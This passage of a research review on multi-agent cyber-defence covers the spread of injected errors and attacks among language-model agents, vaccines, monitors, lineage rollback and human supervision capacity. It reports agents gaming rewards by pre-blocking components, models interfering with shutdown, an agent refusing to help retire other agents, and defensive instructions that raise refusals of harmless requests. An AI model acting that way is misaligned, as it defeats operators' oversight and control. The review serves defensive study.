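Rice and colleagues also tested something close to a directive. Their supervising program had an accurate list of the machines the attacker held and ordered the responsible defender to restore them. If the defender was still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discarded the order without reporting an error. It logged the defender as sleeping but still deducted a point from the defending team for the restoration, which never happened.

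Against the damage-focused attacker, KEEP carried out 60.5 percent of these orders and H-MARL Expert 35.8 percent. When the supervisor waited until a defender was free, both carried out about 99 percent. Waiting improved KEEP's score by 172.7 points per episode and H-MARL Expert's by 316.3. Part of these gains came from the supervisor's timing, because after each order, even a discarded one, the supervisor waited at least 32 steps before sending that defender another.

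The discarded orders also made one defender look harder to control than the other. The damage-focused attacker greatly increased both defenders' losses, and the supervisor at first recovered 48.7 percent of the added loss for KEEP but only 14.0 percent for H-MARL Expert. Rice and colleagues had concluded that hierarchical defenders were harder to direct. Once the supervisor waited for defenders to be free, it recovered 67.3 percent for KEEP and 58.7 percent for H-MARL Expert, a difference that may be due to chance.

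An operator could make the same mistake with Sahoo's Correction Impact Ratio. A defender that never received an order would get a low ratio, just like one that ignored it. A control system should therefore confirm whether each order was accepted, delayed or refused. One solution is to hold an order until the defender is free. In the simulation, compared with deciding only once the defender was free, this made no detectable difference to KEEP's score but lowered H-MARL Expert's by about 30 points.

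The supervisor was a program with perfect information, so these gains don't show what a person could achieve. Against the contest's ordinary attacker, even the supervisor's well-timed orders gave KEEP a small and uncertain gain, and the researchers detected no gain for H-MARL Expert.

### The British programme

The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) ran for four years until March 2025 and spent more than £20 million on over 100 research tasks, according to Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led the work on defensive agents. One of its main experiments compared a single defender with groups of defenders in a simulation of the systems that control a ship's propulsion and chilled water. Defenders could contain an infection, remove it, or return equipment to service. A single defender rarely won an episode, but groups found winning strategies more than 95 percent of the time when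 they saw only 75 percent of the alerts. Groups could still learn to defend the ship when only half of their actions worked.

In one of these groups, one agent came to specialise in containing infections and another in removing them, although nobody had assigned these roles. The specialisation probably helped the group, but it could make a lost agent harder to replace, because the operator might not know which job the new agent had to take over.

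The programme also tried groups of language-model agents, which the company Tulpa gave separate roles such as detecting attacks, predicting the attacker's next move, and speaking for ordinary users. The group averaged −125.4 in a network simulation, against −273 for a reinforcement-learning defender. These scores may not be comparable with those from CAGE 4, because the simulation and its rewards may differ. Groups that periodically lost access to one member chose a wider variety of actions and did better. Frazer-Nash warns that the language models often took unpredictable or inappropriate actions, which limits their use where mistakes have serious consequences.

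Temporarily losing access to a member is also a limited test of regeneration. It shows that the group can carry on without that member, but not whether a newly installed member would learn the right things from its peers.

### A convoy defended before the attack

The same programme funded Co-Decyber, a system for protecting a convoy of automated trucks that follow a truck with a driver. *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, by Cheah, Stone and colleagues, describes a simulated attack that diverts the convoy by sending false position data from a compromised part of a truck's electronics. Each defensive agent controls a particular action, such as isolating a component, cutting its power or resetting the navigation system. When several agents protect the same component, a higher-level agent chooses among their proposals.

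The reward depends only on whether the mission succeeds. A truck earns 5 points for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with it, 2 for arriving without it, and nothing if it doesn't arrive. The researchers measured each run by the highest reward at any single step, then averaged across runs. Without defences, the false data diverted the truck. An agent working alone earned the full 5 points every time, whether it isolated components, cut power or filtered messages. The more realistic version of the attack required two agents to cooperate, one to isolate the source of the false data and the other to reset the navigation system. The pair earned the full 5 points except when the attack came from one of the two satellite-positioning modules. Then the first agent isolated a distance sensor instead, and the reward was zero.

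In training, the agents also learned to score well without responding to an attack, by disabling components at the very start. The attack then could not work, so other agents learned to do nothing. Cheah and colleagues call this early disabling *pre-blocking* and changed the training data, settings and observations to discourage it, but they didn't eliminate it. In the published policy for the two cooperating agents, the first isolates the truck's media module even when the detector reports no attack, and the second resets the navigation system whatever it observes.

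This behaviour makes sense under the reward. A truck that arrives on time with its cargo earns 5 points even if its crew has lost the use of a component for the whole journey. Similarly, a defender penalised only for intrusions could score perfectly by keeping the booking server offline. Cheah and colleagues plan to add a measure of how much of the system remains available.

Penalizing disruption in the reward helps, but someone has to decide how large the penalties should be. CAGE 4 deducts one point for restoring any machine, whether it is a rarely used laptop or a busy server. It also deducts points for the resulting lost work and unreachable services, but a defender still learns to protect users only as well as those penalties represent their needs.

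### Neighbours that share beliefs

*Building decentralised network resilience through adaptive social learning* describes a method that the Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy, developed for defenders to share knowledge without a central commander. Each agent estimates the state of the network from its own observations. It sends neighbouring agents a short update, typically about 256 bytes, and revises its estimate using theirs. It can also give less weight to a neighbour whose report conflicts with local evidence.

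As an invented example of a weighted average, suppose the agent on the mail server estimates a 20 percent chance of an intrusion, and a neighbour reports 90 percent. If the agent gives its own estimate a weight of 0.7 and the neighbour's a weight of 0.3, its new estimate is 41 percent. But if three neighbours all report 90 percent because of the same faulty detector, and each gets a weight of 0.2, leaving 0.4 for the agent's own estimate, the agent counts one error three times and its estimate rises to 62 percent.

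In the institute's simulations, agents trained in small networks defended networks of up to 121 machines without retraining. Frazer-Nash reports that, in an early version, agents trained on nine machines won 88.4 percent of episodes on a network of 50. The institute says agents kept working reliably after it removed up to 62 percent of the connections between them, but it doesn't report how other defenders would have performed with the same connections missing. It is therefore unclear how much of this resilience comes from sharing beliefs.

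The institute says the method also withstands compromised agents that send misleading reports, but it gives no figures on how many the group can tolerate or how convincing their reports can be. Comparing reports with local evidence should expose crude false reports, but, like voting, it helps much less when only the compromised agent can see the machine it is reporting on.

Sharing beliefs has an advantage over sharing rules, because new observations can correct a mistaken belief. An agent that wrongly classifies the booking server as infected may revise that assessment as evidence comes in, but a rule to block the nightly backup stays in force until someone removes it.

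### What happens when a defender is lost or lies

The experiments test different parts of the problem, so their successes can't simply be added together.

| Experiment | Loss or interference tested | Human direction tested |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 with a supervisor | Isolated zones | Orders from a program, not a person |
| Ship control systems | Missing alerts and failed actions | None reported |
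| Co-Decyber | A compromised component sending false data | None reported |
| Belief sharing | Missing connections; compromised agents, without figures | None reported |
| Language-model group | Temporary loss of a member | None reported |

None of the five studies describes a permanent replacement joining the group during an attack. CAGE 4's restore action rebuilds the machine under attack, not a lost defender. The studies therefore do not show whether a replacement would adopt a false belief from its peers or receive a directive issued before it joined. They also do not test whether an operator could withdraw a harmful lesson while a compromised member kept spreading it. These cases matter most for a swarm that shares knowledge and replaces lost members.

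Researchers could begin to fill the gap with a small experiment. They could remove one CAGE 4 defender halfway through an episode, install a replacement from an older copy, and have one peer send it false reports. Meanwhile, a supervisor would forbid all defenders to restore a particular server. The researchers could then count how often the replacement restored the server despite the ban, and measure how much the ban weakened the defence.

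### Limits in training and limits outside the agent

Designers can limit harm during training as well as rewarding success. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the training program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that also keeps expected harm below a limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward, C the total harm to users, E the expected value and d the permitted amount. Suppose C counts the minutes a defender keeps the booking server offline, and d is five minutes a day. A defender that took the server offline for 500 minutes on one day in every 100 would meet the limit, because the limit applies only to the average. Even the limit on the average may not hold if the real network differs from the simulated one.

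An outside filter checks each action before it takes effect. It could prevent the server from being kept offline for more than five minutes a day without a person's approval, which would rule out the 500-minute outage. But it might also reconnect the server while an intruder was still copying data. The filter needs to check effects as well as commands, because a defender forbidden to isolate the server could still stop bookings by killing the booking program.

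A filter can also affect what a defender learns. KEEP has a built-in check that stops it from issuing orders while it is busy. Rice and colleagues trained versions with and without this check, then scored both with it switched on. The version trained without it scored higher after 100 training updates, but from 200 updates onwards it scored 62.6 to 460 points lower in all four pairs of training runs. The check is not a safety limit, so the result may not apply directly to safety filters. Still, it suggests that designers should train a defender with its filter in place and signal to the defender when the filter blocks an action.

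The ARCD programme began applying rules of engagement in its Virtual Incident Response Agent (VIRA), which is meant to give first aid to systems under attack when no expert is present. The rules change which actions the agent selects, but Frazer-Nash reports no measurements of how often they prevented harm or blocked a useful response.

### From simulator to network

A defender trained in a faulty simulator could learn to exploit the faults and then fail on a network without them. *CybORG++* (2024) found that several defensive actions didn't work as intended in the software for the second CAGE contest. The penalty for a compromised machine also depended on how the attacker had got in, and the defender failed to see some intrusions.

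Emulation comes closer to reality because it runs real operating systems or device software on virtual machines. Frazer-Nash reports that the British programme moved defenders from its simulator, PrimAITE, to an emulated network, and installed others on a physical stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's control system. It believes the naval installation was the first of its kind for military industrial controls. Getting agents to run on such equipment is a considerable engineering achievement, but Frazer-Nash gives no success rate, so it is unclear how well they defended it.

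VIRA has gone beyond simulation, responding to a real attack on a physical test network of sensors, a small robot, laptops and servers. In the three published examples, it blocked particular connections instead of shutting down whole machines, and the researchers judged all three responses suitable. The demonstration shows that a trained agent can detect an attack and act on real equipment, but three successful responses can't show how often it would block legitimate traffic in months of ordinary use.

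*COHORT* (2026) provides more systematic evidence. A group of language-model agents proposes, writes and reviews changes to firewalls, switches and routers on an emulated company network that runs the manufacturers' own software. The researchers repeat the same attack with and without each change. They also test connectivity and reject any change that stops machines from reaching one another or the internet.

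Across three network layouts, four kinds of attack and 1,782 attempts, 46.7 percent of the changes hindered the attack and kept the connections working. Only 10.7 percent did so when a single agent worked with the same model and tools. Dividing the work among specialists accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement, and repeated review accounted for the rest. Combining several successful changes reduced the attacker's completed steps by 52 percent, with no further gain after the fourth change.

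More than half of the group's proposals therefore failed at least one test, which is a strong reason to test changes before they reach a working network. *COHORT* leaves deployment to a working network to people. Its connection tests are fairly basic. A rule that blocked the nightly backup could pass them, because the machines would still respond to one another and web pages would still load. The attackers also repeated fixed scripts and did not adapt to the new defences, though a real intruder probably would.

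## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

In *COHORT*, the agents that proposed and reviewed network changes all worked as their designers intended. Other researchers have deliberately made one member of a group faulty or hostile and measured the effect on the rest. Most of these groups wrote software, answered questions or ran a simulated laboratory, so the results apply only indirectly to network defence. They are still the most direct measurements of how a bad lesson spreads among agents that share knowledge in words.

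### Why shared text can act as an order

An agent built on a language model can learn from other agents through notes in a shared memory, messages, and documents it retrieves with a search tool. Some agents also save procedures that worked, often called skills, as text or code for others to use. Most of this information ends up in the model's context, the text it receives as input before generating its next action.

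An agent's orders are in the same context as the notes it reads from other agents. Suppose the agent on the mail server finds a shared note that reads "Alerts about the nightly backup are harmless; close them." An operator may have written it as a directive, a peer may have written it as an observation, or an intruder may have planted it. The words are the same in all three cases. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to keep orders apart from content *instruction boundary collapse*. Ordinary software has a firmer boundary. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out, a processor can block data from running as a program, and a database can keep a user's input separate from the command that handles it.

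Signing the directives solves only half of this problem, because the model may still obey an unsigned note that it reads a moment later.

### One faulty member in a small team

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems of two to five agents. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 judgements about which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the systems did only the programming. The researchers either rewrote an agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes on its own, or inserted errors into its messages. The other agents weren't told that one agent was faulty.

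| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent stands above others, who also talk among themselves | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the top agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one. This is plausible, but they tested only two systems of each structure, and those systems differed in other ways too. The faulty agent was a subordinate in both hierarchical systems. In a flat and a linear system, programming scores were lower when the researchers put the fault into the agent that hands out tasks than when they put it into the agent that does the work (25.3 against 29.3 in one, 22.0 against 26.8 in the other). A hierarchy, like the sentinels in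 the ant-inspired design, may therefore protect a group from a bad subordinate but leave it exposed to a bad superior.

The loss also depended on the task. It was 22.6 percent for programming, 9.9 percent for arithmetic, 5.4 percent for text evaluation and 4.7 percent for translation. Network defence is probably more like programming than translation, because one wrong address in a firewall rule may cut off the wrong machine, while one odd word leaves a translation usable.

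Subtle errors did more damage than obvious ones. The agents caught syntax mistakes fairly well but often missed code that ran and did the wrong thing. In three systems, adding still more errors to a message raised the score, because the other agents then noticed and asked for a correction. The agents also tended to trust a written claim that the code was correct over the code itself. The same tendency would help a compromised defender that reports a server as clean. Faulty roles lowered scores by 18.2 percent in groups running on GPT-4o, compared with 11.4 percent for GPT-3.5, because the stronger model was better at making the hidden mistakes it had been told to make.

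One remedy instructs every agent, as part of its role, to challenge what it receives. The other adds an inspector agent that reads all messages and corrects them. In a programming team with a linear structure, a faulty role lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Challenging raised it to 70.7, the inspector to 74.4, and both together to 75.0, which recovers 96.4 percent of the loss. With errors inserted into messages, the combination recovered about 93 percent. Without a fault, neither remedy lowered the score much, and the lowest was 74.6.

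These results are very good, but they depend on the inspector not being compromised itself. Because it can read and rewrite every message, it would be the most valuable agent for an attacker to take over.

### How far an error travels

A group can also fail because its healthy members adopt another member's error. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one plausible but outdated statement in a single agent's instructions and counted how many other agents came to rely on it. In five of the six widely used agent-team frameworks they tested, every agent ended up relying on the statement, including those assigned to review the work. Where all members read each other's messages, this took at most three message steps.

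How far an error spread depended strongly on which agent it began with. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the workers, an error that began with the central agent reached every agent. An error that began with a worker reached 9.7 percent of the group in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other, because it could spread only if the central agent accepted it.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a simple formula. The chance that agent *i* newly adopts the error in a given round is:

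1 − ∏(1 − βs_j)

Here *s_j* is the probability that agent *j* already relies on the error, β is the chance that an affected agent passes it on, and the product runs over all agents whose output *i* reads. The best-fitting β for decentralised groups was 0.37. An agent that reads one affected peer has a 37 percent chance of adopting the error, and one that reads three affected peers has a 75 percent chance, even if all three got the error from the same source.

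The model also has a recovery rate, δ, for agents that drop the error. The error spreads early on when βρ > δ, where ρ measures how densely the group is connected. In a group of six where everyone reads everyone, ρ is 5, so βρ is 1.85. The fitted recovery rates were between 0 and 0.025, which means these agents hardly ever corrected themselves. The contagion model described earlier relied on replacement to remove a harmful rule, and these figures suggest that the members' own judgement would add little to the effect of replacement.

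The planted statement had an unfair advantage because it was in an agent's instructions. When the researchers inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it usually corrupted the final work in no more than 12 percent of runs. More persuasive versions did so in 32 to 100 percent. A peer's ordinary mistake therefore seems less dangerous than one that looks like approved policy, as a mistake in a shared rule would.

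Deliberate attacks have also spread widely in larger groups. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked an attack through groups of 30 agents. The attack eventually reached 90 to 100 percent of agents running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77 to 97 percent with Kimi-K2.6, and 60 to 80 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna. It reached about one more agent every two time steps. This steady growth suggests that the attack's speed was limited by how often agents exchanged material, and that their resistance had little effect. Exchanging material less often would therefore give defenders more time, but good lessons would also spread more slowly.

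Harmful behaviour spread faster in the simulations in *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where 128 agents talked in random pairs every round. Without a defence, 34 to 63 percent of agents showed the behaviour after 16 rounds and 94 to 99 percent after 50. The setting comes from *Agent Smith* (2024), which warned of this kind of contagion using simulations of up to a million agents. That study is now mainly of historical interest because its models were small and all identical.

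Some more recent models are harder to influence. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas could spread by open persuasion in a team of six coding agents. A harmful idea took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more readily. Adoption was low when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Given the result for GPT-5.6 Luna, this conclusion may hold only for persuasion, because a model that resists persuasion can still pick up something harmful from the files it works with.

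In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, keeping only their files. Some ideas survived being passed from agent to agent ten times. Their wording and even their point often changed, but agents kept passing them on. An operator who searched the shared memory for the original text of a bad rule would miss the reworded versions.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents in networks of 1,000 decided whether to share four social-media posts. The final number of sharers and the number needed to start a large cascade both depended strongly on the shape of the network and on the post, so no single contagion rate applies to all groups.

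### Warnings, vaccines and their cost

If agents distrust every message they receive, harmful instructions can't spread through the group, but the agents can't work together either. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated research laboratory with seven agents. An attacker gave one agent harmful instructions, and the researchers recorded whether the group carried out the sabotage. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of five models and five conditions, including one without any defence.

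Two of the defences were standing instructions. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, were false memories of receiving a malicious request and handling it safely. Each type had a passive version, in which the agent is only wary or refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop malicious requests from spreading. To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues sent agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted.

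| Defence | Runs without sabotage | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The loss of cooperation that the title calls a "security tax" came almost entirely from the instructions. Undefended agents refused about 13 percent of the harmless requests, which can be treated as a false-alarm rate, while agents given a passive instruction refused 48 percent. The active instruction raised one GPT-4o version's refusals from 8 to 83 percent. The vaccines left cooperation unchanged. The active vaccine gave the best average protection, though its lead over the instructions is within the margin of error.

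This matters for directives as well as teamwork. During an attack, an operator may order something unusual, such as taking the payroll server offline during the working day, and a group trained to suspect unusual orders could refuse. A vaccine is much better by this measure, provided that it works on the model in question. For GPT-4o mini, the passive vaccine had no effect, and half of the runs still ended in sabotage, while the active vaccine raised protection to 86 percent. For GPT-3.5, both kinds of instruction made matters worse.

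The cooperation test was rough because it covered only single requests, not whether the laboratory got its work done. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacks were simple. A vaccine also adds an invented event to the agent's memory, so investigators who later use that memory to reconstruct an incident need a way to recognise the invention.

Papadopoulos and colleagues report that adding a short warning about self-propagating ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them. This measure was simpler than those in the laboratory results and had a stronger effect, perhaps because the models were newer or because the warning described the actual threat. A specific warning is easier to follow than a general call for suspicion, but it may fail against a new kind of attack.

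### A cure that spreads by itself

Vaccinating every agent requires access to all of them. Wu and colleagues gave their defence to only four of the 128 agents. These four inspect what they receive and, when they find something harmful, produce a harmless substitute that other agents retrieve from memory in preference to the original. Those agents then pass the substitute on. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the harmful item dies out if the substitute cures affected agents faster than the harmful item reinfects cured ones.

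In simulations with only a few carriers of the cure, the share of agents behaving harmfully peaked at 55 to 78 percent, compared with 99 to 100 percent without the cure, and fell to 3 percent or less by round 50. But between 84 and 92 percent of the agents were affected at some point in the first 32 rounds. A temporary infection does little harm in agents that chat about pictures, as these did, but an infected network defender could wipe a disk in a single round. Sixteen carriers lowered the peak to about 40 percent, so a defence swarm would be safer with many more carriers than the minimum.

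Immunity also wears off, because an agent with limited memory eventually discards the cure along with other old material. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) includes the same decay in its model of infection, and warns that peers could distribute malicious vaccines. That warning applies to the method of Wu and colleagues, whose cure reaches the other 124 agents because they accept it without checking it. If operators required a signature on every cure, they would have to modify all the agents, which the design was meant to avoid.

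A correction that travels from agent to agent could still help human overseers by reaching agents that an operator can't contact directly, such as those in a part of the network that has lost its link to the command node. It would have to include proof of who issued it and stay in memory at least as long as the error it corrects.

### Finding and isolating suspect members

The carriers in Wu and colleagues' system used a language model to decide whether an output was harmful. When the model judged one exchange at a time, it was right in 84.7 percent of cases, with 2.8 percent false alarms and 12.5 percent misses. When it flagged a sample after a bad result in any of three exchanges, accuracy rose to 89.1 percent and misses fell to 3.0 percent, but false alarms rose to 7.9 percent. Each set of three figures adds up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all samples, and the false-alarm rate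 among harmless samples alone would be higher.

Even a false-alarm rate of 2.8 percent is high for a busy swarm. If its members exchanged 1,000 harmless messages every hour, the detector would raise at least 28 false alarms an hour. Wu and colleagues could tolerate this because few agents carried the detector and a false alarm led only to an unnecessary substitution. A swarm that isolated a member after every alarm would soon lose many of its healthy members.

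Other detectors analyse patterns across the group. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes GUARDIAN, which records interactions as a changing graph and flags signs of escalation or collusion. It also describes BlockA2A, which gives agents verifiable identities that operators can revoke. *MASTER* (2025) proposes monitoring agents more closely the more influence their role and position give them. The contrast between central agents and workers in the experiments by Xie and colleagues supports using limited monitoring capacity this way. However, a central agent is also the hardest to isolate without stopping the group's work.

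The group may be the wrong judge of which agents to isolate. In the coding teams studied by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had adopted a harmful idea often discussed converting or removing those that had not. Under a majority rule, such a team could vote out its last unaffected member. An outside controller can at least base the decision on records that the agents don't write.

### Tracing a claim and taking it back

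Xie and colleagues placed their own defence between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a *lineage graph*, a record of where every earlier claim came from and whether anything confirmed it. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass. Claims that contradict them go back to the sender, with the evidence, for rewriting. The rest are uncertain, and the operator chooses a policy for them:

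- pass them on with a warning label
- check only those from influential agents
- check all of them.

A claim that nobody can confirm may still circulate with its label, but it doesn't enter the trusted record. Across these policies, the defence kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs, a large improvement on groups in which an error usually reached everyone.

In the nightly backup example, such a filter would treat the claim that a large transfer at 2 a.m. is theft as uncertain, and a check against the backup schedule would refute it. But the filter can be only as reliable as its evidence. If an intruder had altered the schedule, or if it was out of date, the same check could confirm a false claim or reject a true warning. Checking also takes time, so the strictest policy suits lasting rules better than urgent alarms.

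Rollback in this system means returning a message before its recipients see it. Once agents have stored a claim or acted on it, somebody must also delete it from memory and reverse the actions. The lineage graph helps with the deletion, since it can be rebuilt from old message logs and shows which later claims depend on the bad one. If a group has written 200 notes since an error entered, and 12 depend on it, the graph lets an operator delete those 12 instead of discarding all 200 to be safe.

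Correcting errors early saves much of this effort. Xie and colleagues found that 1.0 rounds' worth of faulty work had accumulated when the correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds' worth when it came at step 6.

### Replacements built from the same memory

These defences leave open what a replacement should inherit when a swarm isolates a suspect member and automatically replaces it. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which proposes a safeguard against malicious spread, describes an agent as a combination of an underlying model, a role, a memory and a set of tools. A replacement can get fresh copies of some of these and inherit the others.

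A reset clears most compromises in an agent that never changes itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails for agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or model weights, since the compromise can be in the parts that survive the reset. The pairs of agents that passed on ideas across ten meetings show this in practice, because each agent began with an empty conversation and picked the idea up again from its files. Lin and colleagues also tested Hermes, an open-source agent whose built-in security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks on the agent's self-improvement process.

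The table shows what would probably happen to each defence if a controller replaced an isolated agent with a new one started from the group's existing memory. The answers are inferred from how the defences work, not from tests.

| Defence | Effect of replacement from the same memory |
|---|---|
| Challenging and inspecting messages | Still works on new messages, but an error already in memory never passes the inspector |
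| Warning or safety instruction | Survives if it belongs to the role that the controller installs |
| Vaccine | Survives if the controller adds it to every new agent, but may have to compete with a harmful note in the same memory |
| Spreading cure | Works only if the memory still holds the cure; otherwise the new agent is open to infection until it meets the cure again |
| Isolation alone | Fails, because the new agent reads what misled the old one |
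| Lineage record with deletion | Works if the controller cleans the memory before the new agent reads it |

Only the last of these removes the cause. It would be prudent to start each replacement agent with only the confirmed entries and add the rest after checking them. The new agent would temporarily have less information than the others, which matters during an attack, but restoring the fault would be worse.

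Lessons stored in a model's weights are much harder to delete. Lin and colleagues note that people can reverse changes to text but can't precisely undo changes to weights. An operator can restore an older version of the model, but then loses everything useful it has learned since. If a swarm must remain correctable, this is a good reason to keep shared lessons in readable text and not change the weights during a mission. Tools that agents write for themselves are another gap in oversight, because no outsider has reviewed them and they tend to stay in use once they have proved helpful.

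### Resistance to shutdown

In experiments, some models have interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down. Models may also resist the shutdown of other agents. In a test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent found files urging it to treat other agents as having inherent worth, took up these ideas about AI welfare, and declined to help a user retire a fleet of outdated agents. The main objection to reading this behaviour as evidence of a stable motive is that it depends heavily on what the model has just read. A brief warning is usually enough to stop agents from adopting ideas like these.

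The objection is sound, but it should not reassure an operator much, because a defensive agent in a swarm also acts on what it has just read, and an intruder may have written some of it. A stop mechanism outside the agent works the same way whatever the agent's reason for resisting.

### From coding teams to network defence

The percentages in these studies won't carry over to cyber-defence swarms. They vary with the model, the arrangement of the group and the content, often by a factor of two or more. Few of the groups had more than seven members, and the larger ones did very simple tasks, such as passing on pictures or posts. Several studies also used models that are now two or more years old, and the newer results conflict.

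Some differences from these experiments should favour network defenders. They can check many claims directly on the machines, such as by testing whether a server still answers. One of the programming teams in the study by Huang and colleagues had a similar advantage because it ran its code through an outside program, and syntax errors hardly hurt its results. But no quick test can settle whether a large data transfer is theft. Messages can't persuade scripted agents or agents trained by reinforcement learning, but these agents can still load a bad rule from a shared store.

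Other differences make network defence the harder case. Agents in a coding team mostly read what their colleagues have written, whereas a defending agent reads emails, files and logs from machines that an intruder may control, so hostile text reaches it during its normal work. It can also do lasting damage within seconds, which makes a remedy applied after most members have been affected far less valuable. Because attacks are full of unusual events, a safeguard that makes agents refuse unusual but legitimate requests would do the most harm during an attack, when operators most need agents to obey.

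The pattern of failure seems likely to carry over to defensive swarms. Errors spread further from central agents than from peripheral ones, healthy agents rarely abandon an error that their peers share, and late corrections have more to undo. These failures follow from how the agents exchange text, and a defensive swarm built on language models would exchange it in the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly describes safety in real events as often non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together. Testing a swarm's members one by one, before deployment or after each replacement, would therefore miss the failures that these experiments found.

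## Studies of people supervising many agents

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person to read an alarm, withdraw a bad rule or order a stop. In a swarm of a hundred agents, that person can attend to only a few at a time. Researchers have measured this limit mainly with simulated drones and robots, and experiments on cyber-defence have covered only parts of a supervisor's job.

### How many agents one person can manage

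Robot researchers call the number of machines one person can manage the *fan-out*. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from the usual formula:

FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. Suppose a defensive agent can work alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute from an analyst. While it works alone, the analyst can help ten others, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is eleven.

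Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a version that counts only the time a machine is active. The minute an agent spends idle while waiting for approval is therefore not counted, which lowers the limit to ten. They also found that their first estimates of neglect time were too high. People often redirected a robot early because they saw trouble ahead, or gave it short tasks because they didn't trust it with longer ones.

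Operators spent little of the interaction time giving commands. They spent the rest checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what it was doing, and working out a solution. Olsen and Wood expect checking to take longer as the number of robots grows, so a faster control panel wouldn't help an analyst much.

The formula works best when problems arrive one at a time. If an intruder makes all eleven agents ask for help at once, the last one waits ten minutes before the analyst looks at it. An attack can also shorten neglect time. If each agent needs a new decision after one minute alone, fan-out drops from eleven to two. A faulty rule that every agent shares could have the same effect without any intruder.

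Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time includes the time a problem spends in the queue and the time before anyone notices it. If an agent's problem waits four minutes on average, the analyst can manage only three agents.

In one study, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. The first level listed the drones' schedules as text, and the second showed them as a timeline. The third also recommended ways to avoid busy periods. At the fourth level, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

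People took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with a problem, and problems waited 35.0 seconds in the queue. Problems that nobody had noticed waited 263.7 seconds. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all delay in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67 percent, and by 36 percent even with the veto system, which left people the least to do.

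Participants who received recommendations struggled most. They spent their spare time perfecting the schedule and missed drones that needed help. Individual differences could explain part of this, since there were only three people at each level, but the result is a reason to be wary of assistants that constantly suggest improvements.

The long unnoticed delays suggest that directing a supervisor's attention could save more time than speeding up decisions. An alarm tied to Sahoo's Control Quality Score might do this if it didn't sound too often. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. If each decision takes one minute, an operator reaches that limit at 42 decisions an hour. A hundred agents that each needed one decision every two hours would require 50. Adding staff helps, but Whetten, Goodrich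 and Guo found evidence in simulations that people who share the supervision of many robots may work better below their maximum capacity.

### When a new command makes things worse

The fan-out formula assumes that a machine's performance gets worse the longer people ignore it. A swarm can behave differently, because its members need time to agree after each command. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) uses the term *neglect benevolence* for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone until it settles.

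In their experiment, 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots around an area 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together. Each time a participant ordered a new direction, every robot at first misjudged it by a random amount. The robots then corrected themselves by repeatedly averaging their directions with those of their neighbours.

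Each participant completed the task without delay, with a ten-second delay in both directions, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Orders to change direction | Connectedness of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.81 | 0.084 | 19.86 |
| Delay | 17.76 | 0.111 | 16.71 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.86 | 0.116 | 18.86 |

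The delay made people give fewer orders, and the swarm stayed better connected, but people found 16 percent fewer targets than they did without the delay. The evidence for neglect benevolence is indirect because Walker and colleagues didn't tell people how long to wait, and because the better-connected swarm didn't make up for out-of-date information. With the predictive display, the number of targets found did not differ significantly from the number without delay.

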